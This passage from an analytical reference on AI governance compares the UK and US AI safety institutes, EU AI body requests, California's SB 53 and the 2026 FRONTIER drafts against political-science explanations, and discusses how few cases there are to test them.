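That could change if voters start choosing candidates based on their AI policies. According to Claims Journal, Abdul El-Sayed campaigned in Michigan for an independent agency with power over AI companies and won a Senate seat. His win proves very little, since he is only one candidate and also campaigned on other issues, but few candidates had ever campaigned for an AI agency before.

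### Three pairs

Comparing two similar cases can rule out some explanations, because whatever the two share can't account for the difference between them.

The UK and US institutes opened in the same month without a statute or any of the six powers, and both later came under a government of a different party. Each government renamed its institute in 2025 and moved control of it closer to the head of government in 2026. So neither the executive route nor the change of party explains why the British institute became much larger and more secure. In November it had well over 200 people and the support of the Cabinet Office, while ABC News described the American one as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and some staff reporting to the White House. The American division had also stopped publishing its research, although it still issues guidance.

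The most likely cause is money, which British ministers can supply themselves but the American institute mostly has to get from Congress. This supports Tsebelis's explanation. But the United States also had the NSA and national laboratories that could test models, which Britain could match only in part, and this would support Wilson's. Labour had also promised to strengthen the British institute before taking office, while Trump had promised to revoke the order behind the American one. With only one pair of cases to compare, all three causes remain possible.

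The European Parliament asked for an AI body in 2017 and again in 2023. The first request led to nothing. After the second, the EU got an AI Office, though not the independent one that members wanted. The Commission had the sole right to propose laws both times, so that rule can't explain the difference. But in 2017 the Parliament could only ask, while in 2023 it was amending a law that could not pass without its agreement. ChatGPT had also come out between the two requests, so these cases can't show whether Tsebelis or Kingdon explains the difference better. The proposals differed too, because the 2017 agency would mostly have given advice and had no AI law to apply.

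California is the cleanest comparison. The same senator sent Governor Newsom a frontier AI safety bill in two successive years, and Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, SB 53. The number of veto players can't explain the different outcomes, because the veto points were identical and Democrats controlled both chambers throughout. SB 53 dropped the first bill's shutdown requirement and board, and its opponents were quieter.

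But other things had also changed in that year. Newsom had received a report from experts he had chosen himself, and the second bill followed it closely. Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, which gave a Democratic governor a reason to show that a state could do it. His first decision had also come five weeks before a presidential election. The two decisions support Moe and Stigler, who both expect a bill to pass after its opponents have reshaped it, but Newsom would have made the same decisions if he had simply preferred his own experts' plan.

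### The FRONTIER texts of June and November 2026

Two versions of Representatives Trahan and Obernolte's proposal can also be compared. The June draft offered companies a three-year preemption. It gave no official the power to suspend a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

By November the bargain looked very different. Like the two rival bills, Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, and it lets the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for testing. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

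Part of this shift matches what advocates had demanded. In a letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for at least binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Trahan's November text meets the demands on evaluations and state laws, but not the one on standards.

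Tsebelis's test suggests why neither version was ready to pass. The three possible outcomes are the present situation, the June bargain and the November text. Trump wants preemption, so he probably prefers the June bargain to the present situation, and the present situation to the November text. House Democrats rejected the June bargain within hours, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that one of their leading members had undercut it. House Democrats presumably like the November text best. Neither text is better than the present situation for both sides, so the present situation continues. The July bill, with its narrow preemption, came closer to giving each side something, but Trahan has since moved away from it.

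Trump's ranking is partly a guess. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so he may object less to mandatory audits than to regulation in general. That could make him more willing to sign an audit law, or give his party a reason to call one unnecessary.

| Explanation | June draft | November text | Prediction for 2027 |
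|---|---|---|---|
| Veto players | Mixed: sponsors from both parties, but most Democrats preferred the status quo | Poor: no Republican sponsor and no preemption to offer Trump | No separate law unless some preemption returns |
| Events | Poor: published before the break-in | Good: follows the break-in, the employees' warnings and an election | Hearings and committee votes early in the year, and a law if another incident changes Trump's mind |
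| Opponents' design | Mixed: generous funding, no power to suspend a model | Not yet tested: the bargaining has still to start | Any bill that passes will first gain time limits, exemptions or court reviews |
| Companies | Mixed: preemption in exchange for audits many disliked | Poor: audits without preemption | Companies offer support in return for one national standard |
| Existing agencies | Good: built on the existing institute | Mixed: a new office beside the institute, the NSA and the Force | A dispute over who tests models for cyber risk |
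| Foreign competition | Poor | Poor | Light duties, justified by the need to stay ahead of China |
| Public opinion | Good | Better, after an election in which AI mattered | Congress passes something with "safety" in its purpose |

The scores are based on each text as its sponsors published it, and another reader might move a few of them by one step. They leave out the rival bills. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the US institute limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. By Tsebelis's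 reasoning, that helps its chances more than its strength hurts them, though one Republican sponsor still leaves it far from the sixty votes it would need in the Senate.

The predictions differ enough to test the explanations. If Congress passes and Trump signs a bill next year that creates a power to block models and contains no preemption, the explanations based on events and public opinion will look much better than they do now. If nothing passes, the veto-player explanation will have held up in its hardest test yet, because voters, the majority party and several companies will all have been asking for a law.

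Informed people disagree about the odds of legislation. Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to favour light-touch rules, which his employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, would welcome. Ed Mills, head of policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters, "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He pointed to a crisis, or the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year, as possible routes.

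A proposal seems most likely to succeed as a small provision in a larger bill. The National AI Advisory Committee and Spain's AESIA were both created this way, and neither needed a majority that cared much about AI agencies. The drawback is that negotiators drop whatever endangers the larger bill, and a power to block models would be an early candidate for removal.

### Studies that compare AI bodies

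Few researchers have compared AI bodies with each other. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the best-known attempt in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They looked for what the British, American and Japanese institutes had in common and found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes all did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other institutions, and safety evaluations were central to their work. The study also records critics' complaints that the institutes were too specialised and might duplicate existing bodies.

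This is a careful description, but it covers only bodies that exist. If every successful institute lacks regulatory powers, that might be because bodies without them are easier to create, or because later founders copied the British one. Comparing three successes can't show which explanation is right, and the comparison was presented as a snapshot. Governments have since removed "safety" from the names of two of the three.

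Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues' study of a possible European AI agency discusses what the agency should do, but it doesn't examine any AI agency in operation.

Neither study was designed to explain why proposals pass. A better test would start with a list of proposals, including failed ones, and score each on the same factors before looking at its outcome. The sixteen proposals in this reference's opening table could be a starting point, but several of their scores would depend on knowing the outcome.

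### How far sixteen cases can go

Sixteen cases are far too few to separate seven explanations. Even if each explanation were coded only as yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, so most would not appear among the cases and a statistical test would be worthless. The factors behind several explanations also tend to occur together. A shocking event moves public opinion, changes what companies will accept and may change a president's mind, all in the same month.

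The cases aren't independent either. The American institute followed the British one, and New York wrote its final law to match California's. If Britain had opened a licensing authority in 2023, some of the countries that copied it might have done the same. Britain's choice of a testing body may therefore account for several of the others, and counting each as a separate success for the powerless model would exaggerate the evidence.

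Ideas that ministers drop in private leave fewer records than bills and vetoes do, so the available evidence may overstate the role of veto points and understate that of private lobbying.

Some outcomes will also change. At the start of 2025, California looked unable to pass a frontier safety law, but it had one by the end of September. Britain had looked about to pass its own, but by then ministers had stopped promising it.
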